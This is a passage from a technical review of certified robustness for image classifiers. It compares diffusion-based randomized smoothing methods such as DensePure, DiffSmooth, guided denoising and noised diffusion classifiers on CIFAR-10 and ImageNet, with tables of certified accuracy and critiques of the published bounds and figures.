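DensePure's gain over the re-run ranges from 4 points at radius 0.5 to 11 at radius 2.0. It is larger at large radii, which require nearly unanimous votes. DensePure beat the best noise-trained method by about 2 points at radius 3.0, where one-shot denoising had trailed that method by 10.

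The re-run is the fairer baseline, but it differs from the published figures by more than sampling error is likely to explain. On ImageNet at radius 1.5, it is 9 points higher. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, it is 7 points lower (56.2% compared with 63.0%). DensePure reached 64.6% there, 8 points above the re-run but less than 2 above the published result. On CIFAR-10 at radius 1.0, DensePure's 37.4% was 5 or 6 points above both.

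Sharper images seem to account for part of the improvement. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, DensePure raised the certified accuracy of a Wide-ResNet from 66% to 77% at radius 0.25 and from 37% to 50% at radius 0.75. For the vision transformer, which is less sensitive to blur, the gains at the same radii were only 3 and 9 points.

DensePure's forty runs of ten steps take 400 evaluations of the diffusion model per noisy copy, or four million per ImageNet certificate. At the speed Zhang and colleagues measured for one-shot denoising on one graphics card, one certificate would take about two and a half days, and certifying 500 images at one noise level would take about three and a half years. Researchers can split the work across many cards, but the amount of computation still rules out routine use.

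Xiao and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest ten runs of two steps each, which would cut the time to about three hours per image. With this faster setting, DensePure still beat one-shot denoising on ImageNet at all three noise levels for two convolutional classifiers.

### DiffSmooth adds noise after denoising

Zhang and colleagues changed the inner vote to repeat the classifier instead of the denoiser, which takes far longer to run. Their method, DiffSmooth, denoises each noisy copy once, then makes 21 versions of the result by adding Gaussian noise of level σ′ ≤ σ. It averages the classifier's probabilities over the 21 versions and labels the noisy copy with the class that has the highest average. The outer vote and the certificate are unchanged.

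The classifier has to recognise images with noise of level σ′, so Zhang and colleagues used noise-trained classifiers. DiffSmooth therefore does not make an undefended classifier robust. Its inner vote also differs from DensePure's, because all 21 versions are the same possible image, the estimated posterior mean, with different noise added. If that estimate looks like the wrong class, as in the earlier example with three points, adding noise to it will not recover the right one.

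Its main benefit is that it gives a noise-trained classifier the kind of image it was trained on. The table shows certified accuracy on 500 ImageNet images, with 10,000 noisy copies of each. The exception is the BEiT row for clean training, which repeats the published result on 1,000 images.

| Classifier | Trained on | Denoiser | Local noise | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
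| ResNet-50 | clean images | one-shot | no | 49.0 | 33.0 | 22.2 | 17.4 | 8.0 |
| ResNet-50 | noisy images | none | no | 48.6 | 37.0 | 25.4 | 18.4 | 10.4 |
| ResNet-50 | noisy images | one-shot | yes | 57.8 | 44.2 | 36.8 | 28.6 | 19.8 |
| BEiT | clean images | one-shot | no | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| BEiT | noisy images | none | no | 70.2 | 51.8 | 38.4 | 32.0 | 17.0 |
| BEiT | noisy images | one-shot | no | 60.2 | 43.8 | 31.8 | 22.0 | 12.2 |
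| BEiT | noisy images | one-shot | yes | 77.2 | 63.2 | 53.0 | 37.6 | 24.8 |

Putting a denoiser in front of the noise-trained BEiT lowered its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 70.2% to 60.2%. Adding local noise after the denoiser raised it to 77.2%. The local noise does not help by itself. When Zhang and colleagues removed the denoiser and added local noise of level 0.25 to images that already had noise of level 0.5, a noise-trained ResNet-50's accuracy on unattacked images fell from 56.8% to 32.0%.

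The table also compares clean and noisy training for the same architecture, which makes it a fairer test of undefended classifiers. Up to radius 2.0, one-shot denoising with an undefended BEiT did about as well as a BEiT trained on noisy images. DensePure, also with an undefended BEiT, beat the noise-trained BEiT by 8 to 16 points at every radius in the table. The comparison is not exact, because the noise-trained BEiT used 224 by 224 pixel images and the undefended one used 512 by 512.

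DiffSmooth came within about 5 points of DensePure on ImageNet at every radius, while evaluating the diffusion model once per noisy copy instead of 400 times. On CIFAR-10, with a noise-trained ResNet-110, it reached 59.2% at radius 0.5 and 37.4% at 1.0, compared with 45.8% and 25.0% for one-shot denoising with an undefended ResNet-110. A classifier trained with SmoothAdv raised DiffSmooth's figures to 62.8% and 41.2%.

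The inner vote added little time on ImageNet. Certifying one image with a ResNet-50 took 564 seconds with one local version per noisy copy, 608 with five and 776 with 21. On CIFAR-10, where the denoiser is smaller, the time rose from 97 to 240 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues also tested DiffSmooth with no more classifier runs than one-shot denoising, using 2,000 noisy copies with five local versions each. This needs a fifth as many diffusion model evaluations. BEiT still reached 75.6% at radius 0.5 and 60.0% at 1.0, but at 1.5 it dropped from 53.0% to 40.1%. With 2,000 copies, the largest possible radius at σ = 0.5 is about 1.35, so certifying 1.5 required more noise (σ = 1.0).

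To motivate the method, Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on the distance between a reversed sample and the original image, and conclude that the sample is highly likely to have the original label. The bound does not support this conclusion. It includes the distance between the noisy copy and the original plus a term about as large as the Gaussian noise itself, so even a denoiser that returned the noisy copy unchanged would satisfy it.

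The certificate does not depend on that theorem, because the standard smoothing procedure treats the whole pipeline as one base classifier. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on guided denoising, calls DiffSmooth risky because it relies on much stronger assumptions than ordinary smoothing. That objection applies to the explanation of why DiffSmooth should work, but not to the certification algorithm, which needs no such assumptions.

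### Looking at the input more than once

DensePure and DiffSmooth use the input once, to make the noisy copy. Using it again during denoising could keep the picture closer to the original, but the usual proof would then fail because the label would depend on the input in a way the noise does not hide. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) shows how to account for repeated use.

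Their tool is differential privacy, which limits how much a published result reveals about the data behind it. If the results for x and x + δ are hard to tell apart, the votes cannot differ much. In the version they use, a procedure has privacy level μ if its two results are at least as hard to tell apart as two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 whose means differ by μ. One noisy copy has μ = ‖δ‖/σ, so the winning label's share cannot fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − μ), which is the half-space formula of Cohen and colleagues. The first privacy-based guarantee for smoothing was loose, but this version gives the exact radius.

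Privacy levels also combine in a simple way. Suppose a program takes k noisy looks at the input, with noise levels σ₁ to σ_k, and each look may depend on what the earlier ones returned. The squares of the privacy levels add up, so the certified radius is the same as for one noisy copy with

σ = 1/√(1/σ₁² + … + 1/σ_k²)

Two looks at noise level 0.71, for example, count as one at 0.5. Adapting later looks to earlier results does not reduce the radius.

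Lyu and colleagues used a noisy copy of a picture to find its relevant parts, then used a second, less noisy copy of those parts. This raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 1.6 points. Reducing the noise works only against attackers who are limited in how much they can change each pixel value, because an attacker with an ℓ2 limit can concentrate the whole change in the parts that remain visible.

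Shpilevskiy and colleagues applied the analysis to a full diffusion process and gave certificates for ℓ2 changes. Their method starts from pure noise and repeats four steps.

1. Predict. The diffusion model estimates a clean image x̂ from the current noisy one.
2. Guide. The program moves the estimate towards the real input x, to x̂ + s(x − x̂), with s = 0.8 or 0.9.
3. Add noise. It averages the result with the current image and adds fresh Gaussian noise, which partly hides the influence of x.
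4. Charge the budget. For each pixel value, the step costs (ws/τ)², where w is the weight of the guided estimate in the average and τ is the standard deviation of the fresh noise. The total may not exceed 1/σ².

Once the budget runs out, the program finishes running the diffusion model without x, which uses no more of the budget. The earlier theorem requires noise levels fixed in advance, but a diffusion model may set τ based on the current image. A result known as a privacy filter allows this if the total budget is fixed beforehand. The certified radius is then the usual one for noise level σ.

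For ℓ2 changes, the guided steps contain no more information about the input x than one noisy copy does. A weighted average of all the looks at x is itself a copy of x with noise of level σ, and nothing else in the looks depends on x. A perfect model would therefore gain nothing from guidance, but a real network may gain if it handles the intermediate images better than one very noisy image.

### What five votes change

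Shpilevskiy and colleagues compared the methods on 250 ImageNet images, with the same diffusion model and undefended BEiT as before. They used 20 evenly spaced timesteps and 10,000 noise draws per certificate. Each cell in the table gives certified accuracy at radius zero, then clean accuracy, in per cent. Certified accuracy counts an image only if the right label provably has more than half the votes. Clean accuracy also counts images where the right label comes first without meeting that threshold.

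| Method | Inner votes | σ = 1.0 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot denoising | 1 | 62.0 / 69.6 | 38.4 / 55.2 | 26.8 / 46.8 |
| DensePure | 1 | 57.6 / 68.4 | 40.0 / 58.0 | 25.6 / 46.4 |
| DensePure | 5 | 61.6 / 68.4 | 45.6 / 55.2 | 31.2 / 45.2 |
| Guided denoising | 1 | 58.8 / 68.8 | 40.8 / 58.0 | 27.6 / 47.6 |
| Guided denoising | 5 | 60.4 / 68.8 | 46.8 / 57.2 | 32.0 / 46.8 |
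| Guided denoising, one-shot finish | 1 | 61.2 / 70.0 | 44.8 / 60.0 | 31.2 / 48.0 |

Each image accounts for 0.4 points, and each figure has a sampling error of about 3 points. With five votes, guided denoising and DensePure differ by two or three certified images at each noise level, so the test gives no evidence that guidance improves on an ordinary inner vote. Replacing the final unguided steps with one-shot denoising raised certified accuracy by 2 to 4 points without any vote, which again suggests that random steps that no longer use the input mostly add variance.

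Using five votes instead of one raised certified accuracy in every case, by up to 6 points. Clean accuracy did not change at σ = 1.0 and fell by two to seven images at the higher noise levels. Shpilevskiy and colleagues say both effects occur because the vote strengthens whichever label is already ahead for a given noisy copy.

Suppose the right label gets 45% of the posterior samples from every noisy copy, and the other samples are scattered over many classes. With one sample per copy, the right label is the most common but cannot be certified, because its share is below one half. With five samples per copy, it wins a copy's vote if it appears at least three times, or twice while no other label repeats. It then wins about 74% of the copies, which is enough for a radius of 0.65σ, so the image counts towards certified accuracy as well as clean accuracy.

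On a harder image, the same vote can make the prediction worse. Suppose all samples are right for 30% of the noisy copies, but for the other 70% only three samples in ten are right and the rest show a single rival. With one sample per copy, the right label gets 51% of the votes, which is too close to half to certify with 10,000 copies. With five samples per copy, the rival wins most of the difficult copies, and the right label's share drops to 41%. The image is now misclassified, which lowers clean accuracy, but certified accuracy doesn't change because the image had no certificate before. With 59% of the votes, the rival would now receive a certificate, even though it is the wrong label.

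## Classifying noisy images with a class-conditional diffusion model

One-shot denoising and DensePure both pass denoised images to a separate classifier, which may misclassify them because of blur or invented detail. A class-conditional diffusion model can classify noisy images without a separate classifier. It takes a class label as an extra input, so it can measure how well an image fits each class, and the class with the best fit becomes the label. With exact densities, this would give the Bayes classifier for noisy images, but a real diffusion model provides only a bound on those densities.

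### From denoising errors to class probabilities

If all classes are equally common, then by Bayes' theorem the most probable class is the one with the largest likelihood p(x | c). A classifier that uses this rule is called a generative classifier. As *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) notes, it needs a likelihood for every class, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of classes.

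A diffusion model cannot compute p(x | c) directly, because that would mean adding up every chain of noisier images that could end in x. Let z be such a chain, and let q(z | x) be the known process that produces it by adding noise to x. Jensen's inequality then gives

log p(x | c) = log E_q[p(x, z | c)/q(z | x)] ≥ E_q[log(p(x, z | c)/q(z | x))]

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Every step of the chain is Gaussian, so each term reduces to a squared distance between two means, and the bound becomes

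log p(x | c) ≥ C − Σ_t w_t E‖D(x + σ_t ε, σ_t, c) − x‖²

Here D is the denoising network with the class c as an extra input, and C is nearly the same for every class. The classifier adds noise to the image, denoises the result once for each class, and returns the class with the smallest total weighted error. If this error is 2.3 lower for "cat" than for "dog", the classifier assigns "cat" about ten times the probability of "dog", since e^2.3 ≈ 10.

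*Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong et al., 2023) proves that this gives the right class probabilities if the gap between the bound and the true log-likelihood vanishes for every class. Equal gaps would also be enough, since a constant shared by all classes cancels out, but the gaps aren't guaranteed to be equal.

In their later paper on certificates, Chen and colleagues found that the bound's weights make a poor classifier. On 512 clean CIFAR-10 test images, accuracy was 44.5% with these weights, 85.8% with equal weights, and 94.9% with the weights used to train the diffusion model. The bound puts most weight on faint noise, where the denoised images for different classes are probably too similar to tell apart.

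*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) also uses the reweighted training loss in place of the likelihood. The reweighted sum is no longer the bound derived earlier, so Bayes' theorem explains the classifier's form better than its accuracy.

### Clean images, joint energies and noisy images

The 2023 classifier labels clean images, which an attacker may have altered. Before classifying an image, it moves the image towards higher likelihood under the diffusion model, to compensate for errors in the model and for the gap in the bound. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 to each pixel value, Chen and colleagues measured 75.67% accuracy under attacks adapted to the defence. This was 4.77 percentage points above the best adversarially trained network in their comparison, but the accuracy was not certified.

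They also claim that an optimal diffusion classifier would be completely robust under the usual limits on an attacker. The optimal model in their theorem minimises the loss on the training and test images together, using the correct label of every test image, so the result is little evidence of robustness on new images.

This classifier is not directly suited to the smoothing vote. It computes errors at noise levels starting near zero and treats its input as a clean image, but smoothing gives it noisy copies, which have almost no density under a model of clean images.

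Joint energy-based models are another kind of generative classifier. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, started from an ordinary network, which returns a number f(x)[c] for each class. They used the same numbers to define a joint density,

p(x, c) = exp(f(x)[c])/Z

where Z is an unknown constant. Summing over the classes gives a density for images, and dividing by that density gives the network's usual class probabilities, because Z cancels. Training combines the ordinary classification loss with a second objective that raises the density of real images and lowers that of images sampled from the model.

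Their network labelled 92.9% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 93.6% for the same architecture with ordinary training. It withstood attacks better than the ordinary network but, at many attack sizes, less well than networks trained adversarially or with SmoothAdv. Training often diverged and had to be restarted. *Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps of Joint Energy-based Models* (Yang, Su and Ji, 2022) raised the accuracy to 96.1%. An ordinary classifier reached 96.2%, or 97.2% with the same improved optimiser.

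A joint energy-based model could serve as a base classifier if it learned the density of noisy images at the noise level used for smoothing. Grathwohl and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of only 0.015 on the 0 to 1 scale, about a seventeenth of the lowest noise level in most smoothing experiments on diffusion models. Later work has used adversarial training to increase robustness. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) describes a joint model of clean images, adversarial images and labels, so its classifier is no longer undefended.

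Class-conditional diffusion models are better suited to smoothing because they are trained on images at every noise level. But they lack a formula for turning their denoising errors into a label for an image that is already noisy.

### A certificate without a vote

Before deriving such a formula, Chen and colleagues tried to certify the clean-image classifier directly. Each of its errors is an average over Gaussian noise. A small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies slightly, so the average of a bounded quantity over that cloud can change only slowly. From this they derived a limit on how fast the class probabilities can change, known as a Lipschitz bound:

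|P(c | x + δ) − P(c | x)| ≤ (1/(2√2)) (√(2/π) + 2/√d) S ‖δ‖₂, where S = (1/T) Σ_t w_t/σ_t

T is the number of noise levels and d the number of pixel values. The proof assumes that the program clips the network's outputs to the range from 0 to 1. Image size hardly matters, since d appears only in the small term 2/√d. The label cannot change within the radius

R = √2 (p_A − p_B) / ((√(2/π) + 2/√d) S)

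where p_A and p_B are now the classifier's own probabilities for the top two classes, not shares of a vote.

The difference p_A − p_B cannot exceed 1, which limits the radius to about 0.39 with the weights used. The bound is calculated as if the probabilities changed at the fastest possible rate along the attacker's whole path. Randomized smoothing avoids this limit because its theorem bounds the rate of change of Φ⁻¹(p_A), which grows without bound as the vote approaches unanimity. A simpler version of the theorem, which bounds the rate of change of p_A itself, cannot certify a radius larger than about 1.25σ.

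The radii they obtained were much smaller than 0.39, averaging 0.0002 with the original weights and 0.009 with equal weights. The average rose to 0.156 when they ignored all noise levels up to 0.5. They warn that this last change, though it makes robustness easier to prove, may make the classifier less robust in reality because the network then works only from very noisy images.

The bound also appears to be very loose. A limit of 0.39 assumes a rate of change of about 1.3 per unit of distance, but a search for the steepest points around CIFAR-10 test images found no rate above 0.02. The search could have missed steeper points, so this does not prove a larger radius.

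### The exact classifier for noisy images

Randomized smoothing gives tighter certificates but needs a classifier that works on noisy copies of the image. Chen and colleagues built two, which they call noised diffusion classifiers. The first, the exact posterior noised diffusion classifier (EPNDC), applies the ELBO argument to a chain that starts at the noisy image y, with noise level σ, instead of at a clean image.

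For each higher noise level σ_{t+1}, the program adds enough extra noise to y to reach that level, and calls the result x_{t+1}. It then compares two predictions of the slightly less noisy image x_t. The first uses y and follows from the known noise process:

[(σ_{t+1}² − σ_t²) y + (σ_t² − σ²) x_{t+1}] / (σ_{t+1}² − σ²)

The second does not use y. It comes from the network and depends on the class:

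[(σ_{t+1}² − σ_t²) D(x_{t+1}, σ_{t+1}, c) + σ_t² x_{t+1}] / σ_{t+1}²

The squared distance between the two predictions, multiplied by a weight and summed over the levels, gives the bound on log p_σ(y | c) up to a constant. The weight is

(σ_{t+1}² − σ²) / (2(σ_t² − σ²)(σ_{t+1}² − σ_t²))

EPNDC returns the class with the smallest sum. For σ = 0, the formula reduces to the clean-image classifier.

Subtracting the two predictions shows why this works poorly in practice. Their difference is proportional to u − D(x_{t+1}, σ_{t+1}, c), where

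u = y − (σ²/(σ_{t+1}² − σ²)) (x_{t+1} − y)

The program therefore compares each denoised image with a target u, which is the noisy image y minus a multiple of the extra noise. With σ = 0.25, the subtracted noise has a standard deviation of about 0.38 at noise level 0.3 and 0.06 at noise level 1.0. The target is noisiest at levels just above σ, where the weights in the bound are also largest. Averaging over many draws would remove the effect of the extra noise, but each draw requires another evaluation of the network.

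The experiments fit this explanation. At σ = 0.25, EPNDC with its derived weights labelled 67.5% of noisy CIFAR-10 images correctly. Dropping all noise levels up to 1.0 raised this to 82.8%. Chen and colleagues could not derive the best weights from theory, and when they tried to learn them, the high variance of the errors made this difficult.

### The approximate classifier

Their second method, the approximated posterior noised diffusion classifier or APNDC, replaces the noisy target with a denoised image. It works as follows.

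1. Denoise once. Compute x̂ = D(y, σ), without a class label.
2. Add noise. For each of a set of noise levels above σ, add extra noise to y until it reaches that level.
3. Denoise by class. Remove the noise from each result once for every class, using the class label as an input.
4. Compare. For each class, add up the weighted squared distances between these images and x̂, and return the class with the smallest sum.

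The approximation is to treat x̂ as the true clean image. The sum then has the same form as the ordinary training loss, so the training weights, which worked best for clean images, can replace the derived ones.

Chen and colleagues also show that APNDC's sum is, up to a constant, a lower bound on the average of log p_σ(· | c) over copies of x̂ with fresh noise of level σ added. APNDC therefore resembles an ensemble of many EPNDC classifiers, each applied to a different noisy version of the same denoised image. Averaging over them reduces the effect of the particular noise in y, and the only extra computation is the single evaluation that produces x̂.

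The equivalence with an ensemble is only approximate, because the bound requires noisy images centred on x̂, but the algorithm adds its noise to y. This mismatch matters less at high noise levels, where the added noise is much stronger than the noise already in y. It does not affect the certificate, which holds for any base classifier.

Chen and colleagues also tested a more obvious method, which denoises y and gives the result to the clean-image diffusion classifier. On CIFAR-10, it reached a certified accuracy of 68.8% at radius 0.25 and 41.2% at radius 0.75. With 100 noise levels, APNDC reached 80.7% and 50.8%, while EPNDC reached 77.4% and 35.7%. EPNDC, which is derived from the exact posterior, therefore did worse than the simpler method at the larger radius.

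### Shared noise and fewer classes

Classifying each noisy copy requires one network evaluation for every combination of class and noise level. With ten classes and 1,000 noise levels, that is 10,000 evaluations, compared with 400 for DensePure and one for one-shot denoising. Chen and colleagues reduced this computation in two ways.

The program can compare classes more reliably if it gives them all the same noisy images. Some noise draws are harder to remove than others, whatever the class, so if each class has its own draws, an easy draw can make the wrong class look better. With shared draws, the difficulty affects all classes about equally and largely cancels in the comparison. On CIFAR-10, as few as eight noise levels then gave about the same accuracy on clean images as many more. Sharing the noise across levels as well brought no further benefit, because it does not reduce the variance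 of the difference between two classes.

Reducing the number of noise levels from 1,000 to 100 lowered APNDC's certified accuracy from 82.2% to 80.7% at radius 0.25, from 54.5% to 50.8% at radius 0.75, and from 38.2% to 35.2% at radius 1.0.

The second saving, called sift-and-refine, matters for ImageNet with its thousand classes.

1. Sift. Compute the error of every class at one noise level. Discard the classes whose error exceeds the smallest by more than a fixed threshold, and repeat at a few more levels.
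2. Refine. Compute the full sum of errors for the classes that remain.

The time depends on the image, because easy images lose most of their candidates at once. On one RTX 3090 graphics card, Chen and colleagues estimate about 3,000,000 seconds (35 days) per ImageNet certificate without removing candidates and 100,000 seconds (28 hours) with this step. They estimate 300,000 seconds for DensePure, but its certificate used 10,000 noisy copies and APNDC's used 1,000, so APNDC took about three times as long per copy.

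They claim that the two savings together cut computation by a factor of 1,000 on ImageNet. Their times for sift-and-refine account for a factor of 30.

Other attempts helped less. A fixed schedule for discarding classes reached at most 59% accuracy on ImageNet in the settings tested. The 2023 paper proposed a network whose last layer returns the predictions for all classes at once, which removes the repeated evaluations but requires training a new diffusion model.

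### Results on CIFAR-10

The main experiment used a published diffusion model with 55 million parameters and 10,000 noisy copies of each image. The table compares APNDC, using 1,000 noise levels, to methods from earlier sections. It gives certified accuracy in per cent at the best noise level for each radius.

| Method | Extra data | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
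| Best noise-trained method | no | 71.0 | 60.4 | 52.4 | 39.8 |
| One-shot denoising, undefended Wide-ResNet | no | 70.6 | 55.7 | 40.0 | 26.1 |
| One-shot denoising, fine-tuned Wide-ResNet | no | 76.7 | 63.8 | 49.5 | 36.4 |
| One-shot denoising, undefended ViT | yes | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
| DensePure, undefended ViT | yes | 76.6 | 64.6 | 50.4 | 37.4 |
| APNDC | no | 82.2 | 70.7 | 54.5 | 38.2 |

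At radii 0.25 and 0.5, APNDC led the next best method in the table by about 6 points, without extra data. It also labelled 91.2% of unattacked images correctly at the lower noise level. At radius 0.75, it led the best noise-trained method by 2 points, and at 1.0 it was slightly behind.

Chen and colleagues certified only 512 test images, so their figures have a standard error of about two points. The leads at the two smaller radii are about three standard errors, ignoring the error in the other methods' figures. The differences from the best noise-trained method at radii 0.75 and 1.0 are too small to interpret.

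The small number of noisy copies probably lowered APNDC's certified accuracy at radius 0.75. That result uses σ = 0.25, where 10,000 copies cannot certify a radius above about 0.8, so certifying 0.75 requires an almost unanimous vote.

Some of the comparison figures in Chen and colleagues' paper differ from those in the original papers. They list one-shot denoising with a ViT at 73.8% at radius 0.25 and 41.6% at 0.75, which they took from Xiao and colleagues, but Carlini and colleagues reported 76.7% and 45.3%. The table above uses the original figures, and APNDC still leads. Chen and colleagues also ran one-shot denoising themselves, with a diffusion model from the same source as their own and a large Wide-ResNet. They got 76.6%, 59.8% and 41.0% at the first three radii, which is 6, 11 and 14 points below APNDC.

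The reported number of network evaluations per image also needs correcting. They calculate it as the product of noisy copies, noise levels and classes, and give 10⁸ for 100 levels, but the product is 10,000 × 100 × 10 = 10⁷. Their figure for DensePure, 4 × 10⁸, is also ten times too high, since 40 runs of 10 steps on 100,000 copies take 4 × 10⁷ evaluations. The fourfold reduction they claim is therefore still correct, but it applies to the version with 100 levels and comes from using fewer noisy copies. The version in the table needs 10⁸ evaluations, 2.5 times as many as DensePure.

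### Results on small ImageNet images

Chen and colleagues tested on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels because they had no class-conditional diffusion model for 256 by 256 images. They certified 512 images, with 1,000 noisy copies for APNDC. For comparison, they retrained a ResNet-50 with several noise-training methods, two of which are in the table. Consistency regularisation penalises predictions that differ between noisy copies, and MACER trains the network to increase the certified radius directly.

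They also tested one-shot denoising and DensePure in front of a ResNet-50, without extra data. In these tests, they reduced each image to 64 by 64 pixels and enlarged it again before classification. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent. The r = 0 column shows how accurately the system that was best at radius 0.25 classified unattacked images.

| Method | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 |
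|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency regularisation | 43.6 | 36.9 | 31.5 | 26.0 |
| MACER | 46.3 | 35.7 | 27.1 | 15.6 |
| One-shot denoising | 41.1 | 37.5 | 30.7 | 24.6 |
| DensePure | 37.7 | 35.4 | 29.3 | 26.0 |
| APNDC | 54.4 | 46.3 | 38.3 | 35.2 |

APNDC led by 7 to 9 points. At radius 1.0, it reached 32.8%, compared with 18.6% for DensePure and 16.6% for consistency regularisation. The lead is too large to be due to sampling error, and more noisy copies could only have helped APNDC. These radii can't be compared with those for full-size images, because a change of a given length is larger relative to a small image.

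The other rows are more directly relevant to undefended classifiers. At radius 0.25, one-shot denoising reached 37.5% and plain training on noisy images, which the table omits, reached 37.3%, a difference of one test image. At 0.5 and 0.75, one-shot denoising fell slightly behind consistency regularisation. DensePure did no better at these radii, although it had clearly beaten one-shot denoising with a large BEiT classifier on full-size images.

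This suggests that much of the advantage of diffusion denoising on ImageNet came from the large classifiers used with it and their extra pretraining data. The CIFAR-10 results for an undefended Wide-ResNet trained without extra data agree with this. The comparison is limited because Chen and colleagues trained the noise-trained networks with settings designed for full-size ImageNet, which may not suit small images, and because shrinking the images to 64 by 64 may have harmed an undefended classifier more than a retrained one.

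### A replacement for the undefended classifier

APNDC is a strong certified classifier built from a published diffusion model, but it replaces an existing classifier rather than making it robust. It can help protect a commercial image-recognition service, or a network trained for a specialised task, only if a diffusion model conditioned on the same classes exists.

Unlike an undefended classifier, the diffusion model has also been trained on labelled images with Gaussian noise at many levels. Chen and colleagues call it "off-the-shelf" because they trained nothing themselves, but in this respect it is closer to a noise-trained classifier than to an undefended one. Its lead over one-shot denoising may come from those labels as well as from avoiding a separate classifier, and their experiments do not separate the two causes.

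They consider the method's benefits mainly theoretical because it is slow. For practical use, they recommend the clean-image diffusion classifier over both noised versions. They expect it to be more robust because it can use faintly noisy images to recognise detail and very noisy ones to hide an attacker's change. They base this expectation on intuition and on results under attack, and can prove less about this classifier than about the noised versions.

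Several papers from 2025 and 2026 try to avoid the running time. The network of Lei and colleagues certifies an ImageNet image in seconds, without computing a separate likelihood for each class. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses a diffusion model's internal representations and generated images to improve adversarial training, so the diffusion model adds no computation when the classifier runs.

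*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) stays closer to the idea of comparing class densities. It bases its certificates on the observation that a pretrained network's internal representations approximately follow a mixture of Gaussians. Evaluating this mixture takes far less compute than evaluating a diffusion model. The paper reports that its method runs 9 to 12 times faster than diffusion pipelines, with competitive results on ImageNet and higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 than its baselines, which include the diffusion denoised smoothing of Carlini and colleagues.

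## Adapting the classifier, the denoiser and the noise level to one another

An undefended classifier is trained on clean images, but even a good denoiser does not return clean images. One-shot denoising leaves blur, which gets worse as the noise level rises. Several groups have addressed this mismatch by training the classifier on denoised images, fine-tuning the diffusion model for a fixed classifier, choosing the noise level for each image, or merging the denoiser and the classifier into one network. Most of these methods raise certified accuracy, but few leave the original classifier unchanged.

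### How denoised images differ from clean ones

In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, published in September 2025, Hedayatnia and colleagues describe the mismatch as a covariate shift, which means that a classifier's inputs in use follow a different distribution from its training inputs. They trace the shift to the diffusion model's estimate of the noise. If the noisy copy is y = x + σε and the network predicts the noise as ε̂, one-shot denoising returns y − σε̂, so

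x̂ = x + σ(ε − ε̂)

The denoised image is the clean image plus σ times the error in the predicted noise. This shift from the clean image would grow with the noise level σ even if the error stayed the same size, and heavier noise is also harder to predict relative to the detail it hides. When 3,000 CIFAR-10 images were noised and then denoised, both the ordinary distance to the clean image and LPIPS, a distance based on a neural network's internal features, rose steadily with σ.

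The error ε − ε̂ has two sources, which the formula does not separate. The network only approximates the posterior mean, and a better diffusion model would reduce this part of the error. The posterior mean also differs from the original image, even with a perfect model. Hedayatnia and colleagues suggest that retraining the diffusion model as a consistency model, which maps a noisy image to a clean one in a single step, could remove the shift. That might remove the blur, but it would not recover the information that the noise destroyed. A classifier that tolerates the remaining error is therefore useful no matter how good the denoiser becomes.

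### Training the classifier on difficult noise

Carlini and colleagues had already fine-tuned classifiers on images with random noise added and then removed. Random noise rarely produces the most misleading denoised images, so Hedayatnia and colleagues search for noise that does. For an image x with correct class c, let x̂(ε) be the denoised image that results from noise ε, and let f_φ be the classifier's probabilities, with adjustable weights φ. Their objective is

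minimise over φ the average of max over ε of −log f_φ(x̂(ε))_c

The maximum makes no sense if taken literally, because Gaussian noise can take any value and could turn the picture into a different one. In practice, the search covers only noise near a random starting point.

1. Draw Gaussian noise, add it to a training image, denoise once and compute the classification loss.
2. Follow the gradient of the loss back through the classifier and the diffusion model to the noise. Move each noise value by a fixed step η in the direction that increases the loss.
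3. Repeat M times, if desired keeping every value within a set distance of its start.
4. Add the altered noise to the image, denoise the result, and train the classifier to give it the correct label.

Most experiments use a single step, with η = 0.1 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for ImageNet. The diffusion model stays frozen, but the classifier changes, so it is no longer undefended.

Altering the noise has the same effect as altering the image, because x + σ(ε + Δ) = (x + σΔ) + σε. The search is therefore an ordinary adversarial attack on the image, carried out through the noise and the denoiser. At σ = 0.5, one step of 0.1 changes each CIFAR-10 pixel value by 0.05, for a total length of about 2.8, which exceeds the largest radius that can be certified at this noise level with 10,000 noisy copies (1.6). The method is closely related to SmoothAdv and XHAT, with a modern diffusion model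 as the denoiser. Adversarial training had already given noise-trained classifiers their advantage at large radii, so it may explain the method's gains at least as well as misestimated noise does.

The table gives the certified accuracy, in per cent, on 500 CIFAR-10 images when a ResNet-110 classifies images denoised by the same kind of diffusion model that Carlini and colleagues used. The published figures for SmoothAdv are included for comparison.

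| System | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended classifier | 61.4 | 45.2 | 30.6 | 23.0 |
| Fine-tuned on random noise | 69.6 | 57.0 | 48.8 | 42.8 |
| Fine-tuned on adversarial noise | 69.6 | 62.8 | 54.6 | 46.6 |
| SmoothAdv, extra data, no denoiser | 74.9 | 63.4 | 51.9 | 39.6 |

Both kinds of fine-tuning help this small network far more than they helped larger ones. At radius 1.0, fine-tuning with random noise alone raised certified accuracy by 20 points, compared with three for the vision transformer of Carlini and colleagues. A network that classifies blurred images poorly has more to gain from training on them. Searched noise adds a further 4 to 6 points at radii of 0.5 and above, but nothing at 0.25.

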